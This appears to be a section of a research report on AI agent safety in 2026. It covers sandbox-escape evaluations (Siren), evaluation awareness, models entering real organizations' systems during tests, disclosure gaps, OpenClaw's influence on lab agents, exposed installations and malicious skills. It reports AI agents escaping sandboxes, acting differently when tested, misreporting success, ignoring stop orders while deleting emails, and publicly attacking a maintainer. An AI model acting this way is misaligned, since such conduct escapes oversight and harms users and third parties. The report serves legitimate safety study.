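One example is Siren, which tests what agents do when their sandbox has a flaw that lets them out. Anthropic now runs it on new models before release, according to *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). An article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives more detail on the design. The researchers built 26 faulty sandboxes and placed them inside a secure outer one. In each of more than 1,700 scenarios, the agent had a routine maintenance task that would have been easier with something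 outside the sandbox, such as a file or password. The instructions sometimes stressed urgency but never gave permission to leave.

杨 reports that Claude Mythos 5 used something from outside its sandbox without reasonable authorization in 25.8 percent of scenarios. The figure fell to 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and to between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for the newest models, which include Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

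The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but they rarely went on to use what they found without authorization. This matters for sandbox design because a model may often find security holes even if it rarely misuses them.

Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models behave better. Its researchers think training on tasks with explicit boundaries may have helped, but only someone with access to the training data and several versions of a model could investigate that properly. Simple instructions also reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent. They told the model what kind of sandbox it was in, what it was not allowed to access, and to stop and report when it lacked permission. A hobbyist could add such instructions to an agent in minutes.

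The results do not measure the risk in ordinary use, because the scenarios were deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and acted differently because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior.

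Other evidence comes from real incidents during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on which the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

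Even a lab with complete records can take months to notice a failure. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* credits this disclosure with prompting a search of Anthropic's own test records. The search found three cases of Claude models entering real organizations' systems.

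The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while preparing records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases as serious. A volunteer project could not run a search that large because its agents' records are scattered across thousands of private computers, if their owners kept them at all. However, although Anthropic had the record of the January incident, nobody there knew about the incident for seven months.

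### How much closed developers disclose

Anthropic is unusually open about its agents' failures, so its experience is a poor guide to what other companies know. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. It covered eight kinds of safety information for each agent, such as safeguards, test results and known incidents. Of the 240 entries, 135 were empty.

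| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Use of a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |
| A program for outsiders to report flaws | 18 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as well as on its model | 4 |

The four agents with their own safety reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Agents for business use had the largest gaps, with 66 percent of entries empty. Developers of these products often leave safeguards to their customers, as the company behind the chatbot platform in IBM's test did.

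An empty entry means only that the researchers found no public information, and the company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index*, also found little about safety, but the two editions used different selection rules, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure has improved.

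Willison, who often tests such products, has complained that developers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for others to judge how far to trust them. In a May 2026 post, he praised Anthropic's review of its containment methods as an exception (Willison, 2026).

Companies also have reasons to be selective about what they publish. Anthropic's figures on inattentive users appeared in an announcement that it was replacing manual approval, and the comparison with OpenAI's agent favored Anthropic. The numbers could still be accurate, but a company has less reason to publish a study in which its new product did worse. Maintainers of a project with a public bug tracker have less choice, because unflattering reports are visible too.

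## From OpenClaw to lab products: what moved and how

OpenClaw's popularity in early 2026 gave frontier labs a reason to build personal agents, which run continuously, remember their owners and take requests by message. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all offered something similar. There is much better evidence that they took product ideas from OpenClaw than that they took safety lessons, partly because copied safeguards, unlike copied features, are usually invisible to customers.

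### What Meta copied

Meta released a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026. About two weeks later, Ansh Nanda, a co-founder of an AI app, asked Muse whether it was based on OpenClaw. *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the exchange. Muse said it didn't know. Nanda then told it to fetch OpenClaw's public code and compare the files with its own, and Muse said the match was no coincidence.

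A chatbot's agreement with a leading question is poor evidence, but other users made their own comparisons and found the same thing. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, memories and notes about its owner in plain text files, which the model reads at the start of each session. Muse had files with the same names, and its SOUL.md, which sets the agent's personality and the limits of its behavior, was almost identical to OpenClaw's. A team working independently would be very unlikely to choose that name and write nearly the same sentences.

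Nat Friedman, head of product at Meta Superintelligence Labs, then confirmed the connection. According to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, Friedman wrote that Meta had built Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it. He also wrote that Steinberger "got those things exactly right", referring to the file names and the text. Meta therefore absorbed a product design and credited its source. Nobody has published a comparison of the two programs' code, so outsiders can't check that Meta wrote its own, although OpenClaw's license would have let Meta copy OpenClaw's code.

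Friedman described the goal as something like OpenClaw that would also be safe, easy to use and able to serve billions of people. So although he credited OpenClaw, he treated safety as something Meta had to add.

One of the copied files touches on safety. OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md describes the agent as a guest with access to someone's messages, files and perhaps home. It also includes an instruction to look for an answer before asking a question, which could encourage the overeager behavior in Anthropic's incident log. Both lines are advice to the model and would not restrain a hijacked one. According to Muse's reply to Nanda, its version is a shortened copy, which may omit the line about being a guest.

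Meta may also have picked up a containment technique from OpenClaw's users. The Information reported in *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw* that some owners ran the agent on a separate computer, often a Mac mini (a small Apple desktop), to keep it away from their other devices. Friedman said he bought several hundred Mac minis for his team after trying OpenClaw in January, so Meta's staff had the equipment to do the same. Muse uses much the same idea, giving each user a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud.

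The resemblance is weak evidence, though. A company with large data centers would probably run such a product on virtual machines anyway, and many owners bought Mac minis because they wanted an always-on computer. Meta also had its own failures to learn from. In March it confirmed to Axios that an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that a colleague acted on the advice, which gave employees access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said it had no evidence that any of them viewed the information. By then Meta had published its Rule of Two, which credits Willison and Chromium.

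Friedman acknowledged OpenClaw's influence only after users had found it, which they could do because Muse could read and repeat its own text files. They could not have found an approval rule or a network filter on Meta's servers this way. The lack of a similar acknowledgment for safeguards is therefore only weak evidence that Meta didn't copy any.

### Steinberger at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on February 15, 2026, that Steinberger was joining the company to work on personal agents. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Steinberger as wanting to build an agent "that even my mum can use". He wrote that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" and access to the latest models and research. So he expected to get at least some of the safety knowledge he needed from a lab.

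Altman predicted that the work would "quickly become core to our product offerings", according to *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that collects the announcements. Steinberger has since written on the OpenClaw website that he runs a team at OpenAI called Claw Labs, which "works on shared product improvements". No known public record ties a particular product to the team. In October, Steinberger said he had used $10 million worth of AI tokens in the previous month and that "not all of that is useful", according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator spent $10 million on AI tokens last month* (2026). That indicates a generous budget but doesn't show the results.

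The obvious candidate is Dots, which OpenAI released on September 29, seven and a half months after the hiring announcement. A Dot is a persistent agent inside ChatGPT that can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) compared Dots to OpenClaw and Muse. During several days of testing, his Dot sorted his email and Slack messages and warned him that a new flight time would clash with a meeting request he hadn't read. He found it too buggy to recommend yet.

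Dots are built differently from OpenClaw, however. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), a summary of a newsletter, describes a central model that hands tasks to other chats and relies heavily on connections to services such as calendars and email. OpenClaw has relied more on text files for personality and memory. Although OpenAI hired Steinberger, its product looks less like OpenClaw than the one from Meta, which had also made him an offer and whose product included OpenClaw's files.

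Steinberger may still have taught his colleagues a great deal that wouldn't show up in file names. Someone who has dealt with hundreds of advisories will know which parts of a design tend to fail. Much of that knowledge is what von Hippel calls "sticky", or hard to transfer, so hiring the person is one of the few ways to acquire it. But the grade "carried by people" requires a lesson to have moved with the person, and no safeguard in Dots has a known link to Steinberger or his team.

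Each Dot works on its own cloud computer, so a misunderstood request to tidy a folder is less likely to destroy files on the owner's laptop. This seems to address one of OpenClaw's problems, but the reason Shipper gives for the design is that the agent can keep working while the laptop is closed. The cloud computer does little about the lethal trifecta, because a Dot that reads email and uses Slack still has private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out.

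The other feature is the choice of model. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had dropped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that executives stressed to users that Dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. OpenClaw agents had falsely reported success in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment in February, but OpenAI found the fault in its own model and would have had the same reason to drop it if OpenClaw had never existed.

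### Dispatch and Claude Code Channels

Anthropic moved sooner, releasing Dispatch in March 2026. Dispatch lets a user start Claude Cowork tasks from a phone while the agent works on the user's computer. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Code Channels, which connects Claude Code to the messaging services Telegram and Discord. VentureBeat said Channels offered some of the core functions that had made OpenClaw popular.

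| | OpenClaw | Anthropic's agents in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests by message | Telegram, Discord, WhatsApp and others | Telegram and Discord through Channels; a phone through Dispatch |
| Who may give orders | Senders on an allowlist | Accounts linked by a pairing code, in Channels |
| Isolation | Container available but off by default | Cowork runs in a virtual machine by default |
| Approval | Commands checked against an approved list | Cowork asks before editing files by default |
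| Installation | Commands typed in a terminal | Desktop app for Cowork; a terminal for Channels |

The pairing code in Channels works as follows:

1. The user creates a bot account on Telegram or Discord and connects it to Claude Code.
2. The user sends the bot a message from a personal account and receives a code.
3. The user types the code into Claude Code on the computer, which links the personal account to the agent.

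A stranger who finds the bot can't complete the third step without access to the computer. OpenClaw's maintainers had just fixed 13 flaws that let a sender get past an allowlist by adopting a permitted name. Pairing prevents this if the software stores the account's permanent identifier and checks that instead of the display name. Anthropic publishes the Telegram and Discord plug-ins on GitHub, so outsiders can check whether they do this. Pairing doesn't help if the user forwards a hostile message, because the message then comes from an approved account.

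Cowork's defaults are clearly more cautious than OpenClaw's, but its virtual machine can't contain actions that the agent takes in the user's ordinary programs. In the same week as The Information's article, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to take over a person's computer and use any application on it. The entrepreneur Gael Breton quipped that Dispatch could do 90 percent of what OpenClaw does "in a 90% more secure way", but nobody had measured either figure.

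The timing suggests that OpenClaw influenced these features, and Axios reported that excitement about it had led Anthropic, Nvidia and others to speed up their work on agents. Still, Anthropic was already moving in this direction. It released Cowork in January after building it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent that could threaten dozens*). Channels relies on the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

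Influence also went from the labs to OpenClaw. Steinberger's agent originally ran on Claude, and its first name was a play on the model's. Axios reported that the attention Cowork received in January brought more users to OpenClaw. The features in Dispatch and Channels therefore count only as similar to OpenClaw's, although Anthropic's engineers were probably watching OpenClaw closely.

### Safeguards the labs already had

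A lab that had a safeguard before OpenClaw became widely known in January 2026 almost certainly didn't learn it from OpenClaw.

| Safeguard | Dated record from a lab | Grade, relative to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| User approval of risky actions | OpenAI's 2023 paper on agents; the original version of Claude Code | Independent |
| Sandbox | Claude Code, 2025 | Independent |
| Defenses against prompt injection | OpenAI's browser agent Atlas, October and December 2025 | Independent |
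| Check on who is sending messages | Channels, March 2026 | Similar only |
| Separate computer for each user's agent | Muse and Dots, September 2026 | Similar only |
| Review of add-ons | OpenAI's catalog of approved partner software, September 2026 | Similar only, and perhaps not a security measure |

The labs' early work on prompt injection is especially well documented. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Willison recorded that the company's security chief had listed protections including a rapid response system for blocking new attacks. That December, OpenAI strengthened Atlas with a newly trained model and better safeguards around it, in response to a new class of attacks that its own automated testing had uncovered. In January, Anthropic warned Cowork's first users that prompt injection could still get past its defenses, and that securing an agent's actions in the real world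 was "still an active area of development in the industry".

Checks on senders are the best candidate for a lesson that labs took from OpenClaw. Claude Code had much less need for them until it could receive messages from outside, and by then OpenClaw's maintainers had published detailed accounts of how such checks fail. An Anthropic engineer designing Channels could have read those accounts in an afternoon. But pairing codes are also a familiar way to link a phone to a television or headphones, so the engineer could have arrived at the same design without reading them.

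The review of add-ons is harder to judge. OpenClaw's maintainers began scanning skills on ClawHub after people uploaded malicious ones. In September, OpenAI announced a directory of apps that run inside ChatGPT and a separate catalog of approved partner software for large customers. Approval for the catalog may be mostly commercial. Phone makers had been reviewing apps for well over a decade, so both OpenClaw and OpenAI had an older example to follow.

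A lab that already had its own command filter could still learn from OpenClaw how such filters fail. For example, a program may accept abbreviated options, or approving one program can amount to approving dozens. Engineers constantly pick up small lessons like these and rarely credit anyone. If labs did absorb much from OpenClaw's advisories, most of it was probably lessons of this kind, which are the least likely to leave public evidence.

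OpenClaw's failures may also have changed what companies thought customers wanted. Perplexity, an AI search company, presented its own agent as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw at its first developer conference in March. VentureBeat listed Anthropic's reputation for safety as one of the advantages of Channels. Public alarm about OpenClaw made it easier for the companies to sell safeguards they already knew how to build, though they may have learned no new technique from the project.

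### NVIDIA's layer around OpenClaw

The clearest reuse of OpenClaw's code was by NVIDIA, which mainly sells chips. At its conference in March 2026, the company introduced NemoClaw, a set of services that it said would make OpenClaw more reliable and secure. ClawBeat's *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* (2026), which summarizes an article on the technology site Spyglass, describes NemoClaw as a security layer on top of OpenClaw. NVIDIA also developed OpenShell, software for running agents in isolation.

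NVIDIA built directly on OpenClaw, so this counts as absorption through code under the report's grades. But NVIDIA is not mainly a frontier lab, and it took OpenClaw's functions while supplying the protection itself. Microsoft and Apple had done nearly the opposite with PaX, offering protections that a volunteer had already published.

NemoClaw also makes it easier for other companies to use OpenClaw without writing their own safeguards. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the conference that every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". NVIDIA benefits when more agents run, because they need computing power.

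### What OpenAI gave the project

OpenAI pays for some of OpenClaw's use of AI models and has made commitments meant to keep the project open and independent under its new foundation. It also provided Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in code and helps fix them.

A more direct transfer came through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenClaw's owners used to have to approve either every request or none. OpenClaw now lets a plug-in run the model and its tools. An owner who uses a GPT model can have Codex do this, and the agent then works under Codex's controls. One of these controls, Guardian, checks actions one by one. It serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's auto mode, which also addresses people's weariness with approving requests.

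Here, a containment technique moves from a lab to hobbyists through code, the direction that user-innovation theory addresses least. The technique covers only owners who choose GPT models and set up Codex as the harness, so those who run another company's model need a different solution.

OpenAI's largest contribution to open-source security is Patch the Planet, which it announced with the security company Trail of Bits on June 22, 2026. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want, then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, reproduce each finding, discard duplicates and false alarms, and write fixes. The maintainers decide which fixes to accept. Participating projects also receive ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for OpenAI's models, and some get access to Codex Security.

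The first participants included curl, Python and Go. OpenClaw was not named at the launch, though its September audit came through the program. In the first week, maintainers accepted 37 of the 64 code changes the engineers proposed and closed 19 of the 51 reported issues with a fix. Trail of Bits also says GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of odd input to see what breaks. The company estimated that one of its specialists would have needed two or three weeks.

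Another of the program's tools searches for new examples of old mistakes. Suppose the starting point is OpenClaw's flaw in matching senders by name:

1. The system takes the published report and extracts the pattern, in this case a permission that depends on something a stranger can change.
2. It searches other code for places that fit the pattern.
3. Separate AI judges discard likely false alarms and duplicates.
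4. Engineers confirm the remaining cases by hand.

OpenClaw's advisories describe the same few mistakes in many places, so a search of this kind should work well on its code. The same method could also turn those advisories into tests for a lab's own agents. The lab would then learn from every published flaw, including small ones, without anyone reading the reports or remembering where a lesson came from. That would make absorption much faster and even harder to trace, though attackers can use published flaws in the same way.

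The wider security project that includes Patch the Planet has shown how much even careful volunteers can miss. OpenAI reports that its models found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the system whose slow improvement Ozment and Schechter had measured, and that the flaw could give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Both Trail of Bits and OpenClaw's maintainers concluded that finding flaws had become easier than sorting them. Without guidance, AI models rated every flaw as critical. Trail of Bits got far fewer false alarms when a project had written down what it was trying to protect, and it credited the documentation of PyCA, which develops encryption software for Python. OpenClaw's maintainers had written their trust model to help with the same sorting. Their hobbyist project had learned this lesson about managing security reports by the spring, but the published credit went to PyCA,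 a different volunteer group.

OpenAI employs OpenClaw's founder, supplies some of the project's security tools and sponsored its audit, which makes it harder to judge whether OpenAI later absorbs safety knowledge from the project. If Dots and OpenClaw adopt the same safeguard in 2027, it may have originated in either one or with people who work on both.

### The dispute over the name

Anthropic's complaint in January concerned only the project's name, which sounded like "Claude", and didn't restrict the code or the ideas. Companies have to protect their trademarks to keep them. But the complaint seriously disrupted a project that depended on one person. Fortune (2026) reports that people connected with cryptocurrency briefly hijacked Steinberger's accounts while he was renaming them.

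Steinberger told Lex Fridman in an interview that he had been "close to crying" and had considered deleting the project. He was acting as his own lawyer and security team while OpenClaw was becoming famous and the first large wave of security reports was arriving. Since the code was public, others could have continued the project without him. But they, and any lab that hoped to learn from him, would have lost the person who knew most about why it worked as it did.

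He joined one of Anthropic's main competitors less than three weeks after the first name change. There is no evidence that the dispute caused the move, and he gave other reasons.

### Who pays for the model

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people use their Claude subscriptions to run third-party frameworks such as OpenClaw. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, while developers who connect their own software to a model normally pay per token.

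The difference matters a lot for agents that run continuously. The OpenClaw owner who complained on Reddit about an overnight loop had used about two million tokens in six hours. At that rate, an agent would use 8 million a day, or 240 million in 30 days, far more than most people could use by typing questions. A company that charges a fixed price has a strong commercial reason to exclude such customers, whatever it thinks of open source.

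Steinberger disagreed and accused the labs of copying popular features into their closed products and then shutting out open source. The timing fits his claim, since Dispatch and Channels came out in March and the restriction followed in April. But the timing doesn't establish a motive, and Steinberger worked for a competitor by then.

OpenAI, by contrast, let people sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account, which Altman announced on May 2 (Daily AI Bites). The New Claw Times (2026) reported that OpenClaw had 3.2 million users and that Anthropic had "shut the same door" a month earlier. In September, OpenAI extended the arrangement to about 15 partners, whose apps can draw on a customer's ChatGPT subscription.

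Anthropic's restriction may have affected what its engineers could observe directly, though they could still read OpenClaw's code and advisories. When an agent uses a hosted model, its requests and the text it has read pass through the model company's servers. When Atlas launched, Willison pointed out that OpenAI, as a centralized company, could watch its entire user base for signs of new attacks. A company that supplies the model for thousands of OpenClaw agents could do the same, within the limits of its privacy rules, and could notice a successful prompt injection that the owner never sees and so never reports. OpenClaw's maintainers can't do this because each agent runs on its owner's computer.

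## Who was harmed while the lessons were learned

Some people who ran OpenClaw were harmed, and so were some who had never used it. Reports from 2026 often conflate confirmed harm, exposure, and possible harm. Confirmed harm is damage that someone has suffered. Exposure means that an outsider could have broken in or taken data, whether or not anyone did. Possible harm is what experts expected to happen next. Most of the large numbers published about OpenClaw measure exposure.

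### Installations open to the internet

OpenClaw's gateway should normally accept connections only from the computer it runs on. Some owners open it to the whole internet to reach their agent from elsewhere, and others do so by accident. Kasabji's *The OpenClaw security crisis* describes one such accident. An owner puts another program in front of the gateway to handle outside visitors, and every visitor then appears to come from the owner's computer, which OpenClaw trusts.

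Security companies count exposed installations by scanning the internet for servers that look like OpenClaw. Published totals range from about 18,000 to 245,000, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites about 500,000. The totals differ partly because the companies scanned at different times. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes growth from around 1,000 installations to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the company's first 24 hours of scanning, and the number kept rising as more people installed OpenClaw.

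The counting method can matter even more. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) explains that some tools recognize OpenClaw from the form of a server's replies, while others count only servers that announce the program by name. Two methods can produce counts that differ a thousandfold on the same day. Censys' January search covered only pages with Clawdbot or Moltbot in the title, so it would have missed any page that already used the name OpenClaw. Counts also depend on what a company treats as one installation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 installations SecurityScorecard counted shared 28,663 internet addresses.

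The figure of 245,000 servers is probably a mistake. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) lists about 65,000 servers found by Shodan and about 180,000 found by ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected devices. The 245,000 is the sum of the two, but both engines scan the same internet, so it counts many servers twice. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* sensibly gives the two numbers as a range.

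| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys, by page title |
| By February | 42,665 | Maor Dayan, an independent researcher |
| February | 40,214, later 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, by the form of replies |
| By late March | More than 18,000 | Gen Threat Labs |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Live checks cited in *ASTELD* |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Censys, by the form of replies |
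| May | About 65,000 | Shodan |
| May | About 180,000 | ZoomEye |

The evidence is too inconsistent to show whether public warnings reduced exposure. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53 percent between February and the end of March as owners responded to warnings, but it based that figure on counts from two different companies. Censys' own counts nearly tripled between January and March, although its search had also changed.

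An exposed installation is also not necessarily open to strangers. Most of those that Censys found still required an access token. Kasabji reports that Dayan verified 5,194 of the 42,665 as vulnerable, or about 12 percent. SecurityScorecard's estimates were higher but inconsistent: 63 percent in Infosecurity Magazine's article and 35.4 percent in the company's own article. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused them.

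Attackers were looking for OpenClaw systems. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy servers to observe attackers, recorded 52 queries for OpenClaw and other AI tools between March 10 and April 13. On March 31, a separate monitoring company saw 9,993 addresses probing the network port that OpenClaw normally uses, though other programs also use that port. Neither count measures successful break-ins.

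Owners might not know about a break-in. Akhond and colleagues discuss a Reddit post about an installation with an open gateway, no sandbox, unencrypted passwords and inadequate logs. With those logs, the owner would have had trouble telling whether a stranger had read the passwords. The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that few break-ins occurred.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

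The evidence of deliberate attacks through skills is much better. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. Attackers posted skills that claimed to track cryptocurrency, summarize videos or keep OpenClaw up to date. In the instructions, they told owners to first install an extra program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

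Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious ones. Of those, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. By February 16, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Bitdefender, another security company, counted about 900 around the same time.

Later studies used stricter or different standards. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 skills that researchers confirmed by hand, counting copies separately. They didn't have time to check everything their tools had flagged, so 76 is a minimum. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, examined the latest public versions of 67,453 skills on May 31. ClawHub's automatic review had labeled 206 of them malicious.

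| Count | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Koi, February 16 | 824 | More than 10,700 | About 8% |
| Bitdefender, February | About 900 | Not clear | 17% or 20%, depending on the report |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 76 | An older copy of ClawHub | Not estimated |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% |

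The fall from 12 to 0.3 percent doesn't measure how much safer ClawHub became. Its moderators had already removed many malicious skills, and the addition of tens of thousands of new skills had lowered the malicious share further. The May label came from a language model and covered some tools that helped users evade website protections without harming the person who installed them.

None of these figures is a count of victims. McKerchar writes in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that some malicious skills led to infections with password-stealing software. McKerchar is the security chief of Sophos, which sells protection against such software, but the claim is plausible given how many skills carried it. The attacks are confirmed, but the number of people they harmed is unknown.

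### What the scanners missed and wrongly flagged

After the first reports, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. Cyber Security News reported at the time that OpenClaw's team expected some false alarms and warned users that a clean scan was no guarantee. ClawHub later added more checks. As Koc and colleagues describe it, the system works roughly as follows:

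1. VirusTotal compares a skill's files with the findings of about 70 antivirus programs and reputation services.
2. A second scanner looks for risky patterns in the code and text, such as commands that delete files or passwords left in the open.
3. NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines the written instructions and the access the skill requests.
4. ClawScan, a review by a language model, considers all three results along with information about the skill's origin, and labels it clean, suspicious or malicious.

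The three scanners seldom agreed. At least one flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but in 82 percent of those cases only one did. All three flagged just 468. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labeled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. VirusTotal relies on antivirus programs, which recognize harmful files, while SkillSpector looks for excessive permissions, so disagreement alone can't show which scanner is wrong.

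In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested accuracy by having two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Scanner | Share of skills needing attention that it flagged | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Pattern scanner | 22% | 75% |

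Reviewers also thought that 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged needed attention. They counted anything a person ought to look at, including careless handling of private data, so this figure is not an estimate of how many skills were attacks. The sample came from only 276 skills, chosen partly because their files had not changed since March, so these rates may not hold for ClawHub as a whole.

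Some real attacks got past security checks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detection tool that found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three sites with security checks, including ClawHub. The tool also raised many false alarms. Reviewers confirmed 400 of the 620 skills it flagged across seven sites.

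False alarms hurt honest authors, whose work carries a warning until a moderator removes it. Appeals against mistaken flags made up about 460 of the 700 or more moderation cases that OpenClaw closed in one month. This share of the moderators' workload is a poor measure of the filter's error rate, partly because many wrongly flagged authors may never have appealed.

Owners are also worse off if warnings become too common to be useful. ClawScan labeled 38 percent of all skills suspicious in May. *Context Matters* (2026), which found similar disagreement among scanners on another site, warns that many false alarms could reduce trust and confuse users. Owners could not rely on one another's reviews either. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 percent of skills had no stars and no comments. OpenSSL similarly had hardly anyone reading its code despite its thousands of users.

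### Summer Yue's inbox

In February, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted about an OpenClaw agent that had started deleting messages from her inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes her as having told it to "confirm before acting". Her orders to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

Yue was not careless by the standards of OpenClaw's users. She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records her explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the framework compacts it by replacing older parts with a summary, which can leave out an important sentence.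 A real inbox usually contains far more text than a test one, so it is more likely to trigger compaction.

The reports disagree about the damage. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says the agent deleted hundreds. All of these reports rely on Yue's own posts and don't establish whether she recovered the messages. The account is still good evidence of a failure mode, because its cause follows from how agents work. An instruction in the conversation is only text, so compaction can remove it. An approval rule in the framework's code would have survived compaction and blocked the deletions until she agreed.

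Yue already worked at Meta, so the lab could learn about this failure without hearing of it from hobbyists. Meta released its own personal agent seven months later, but there is no known link between Yue's experience and any safeguard in it.

### People who had not chosen an agent

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in the same week that OpenClaw became famous. It was a separate project, but many of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Kasabji reports that Moltbook's database exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, the codes that agents used to identify themselves to the site. The people affected had mostly chosen to sign up, though they could hardly have known how badly the site protected its database. It is not known how many of the tokens were misused.

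Exposed OpenClaw installations also contained other people's information. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that outsiders could obtain complete chat histories from some of them. A chat history includes messages from the user's friends and colleagues, who may never have heard of OpenClaw.

MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, let agents create profiles and talk to possible partners for their owners. In February, the news agency AFP reported on Jack Luo, a computer science student whose agent had made him a profile and begun screening matches without his explicit direction, though he had chosen to run the agent and told it to explore. AFP also found a profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. Unlike Luo, she had done nothing to bring this about, and anyone who wrote to the profile was deceived.

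The same month, an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The post was public, but outsiders could not easily tell how far the agent's owner had directed it. Shambaugh had to defend his reputation against an agent whose owner he couldn't identify.

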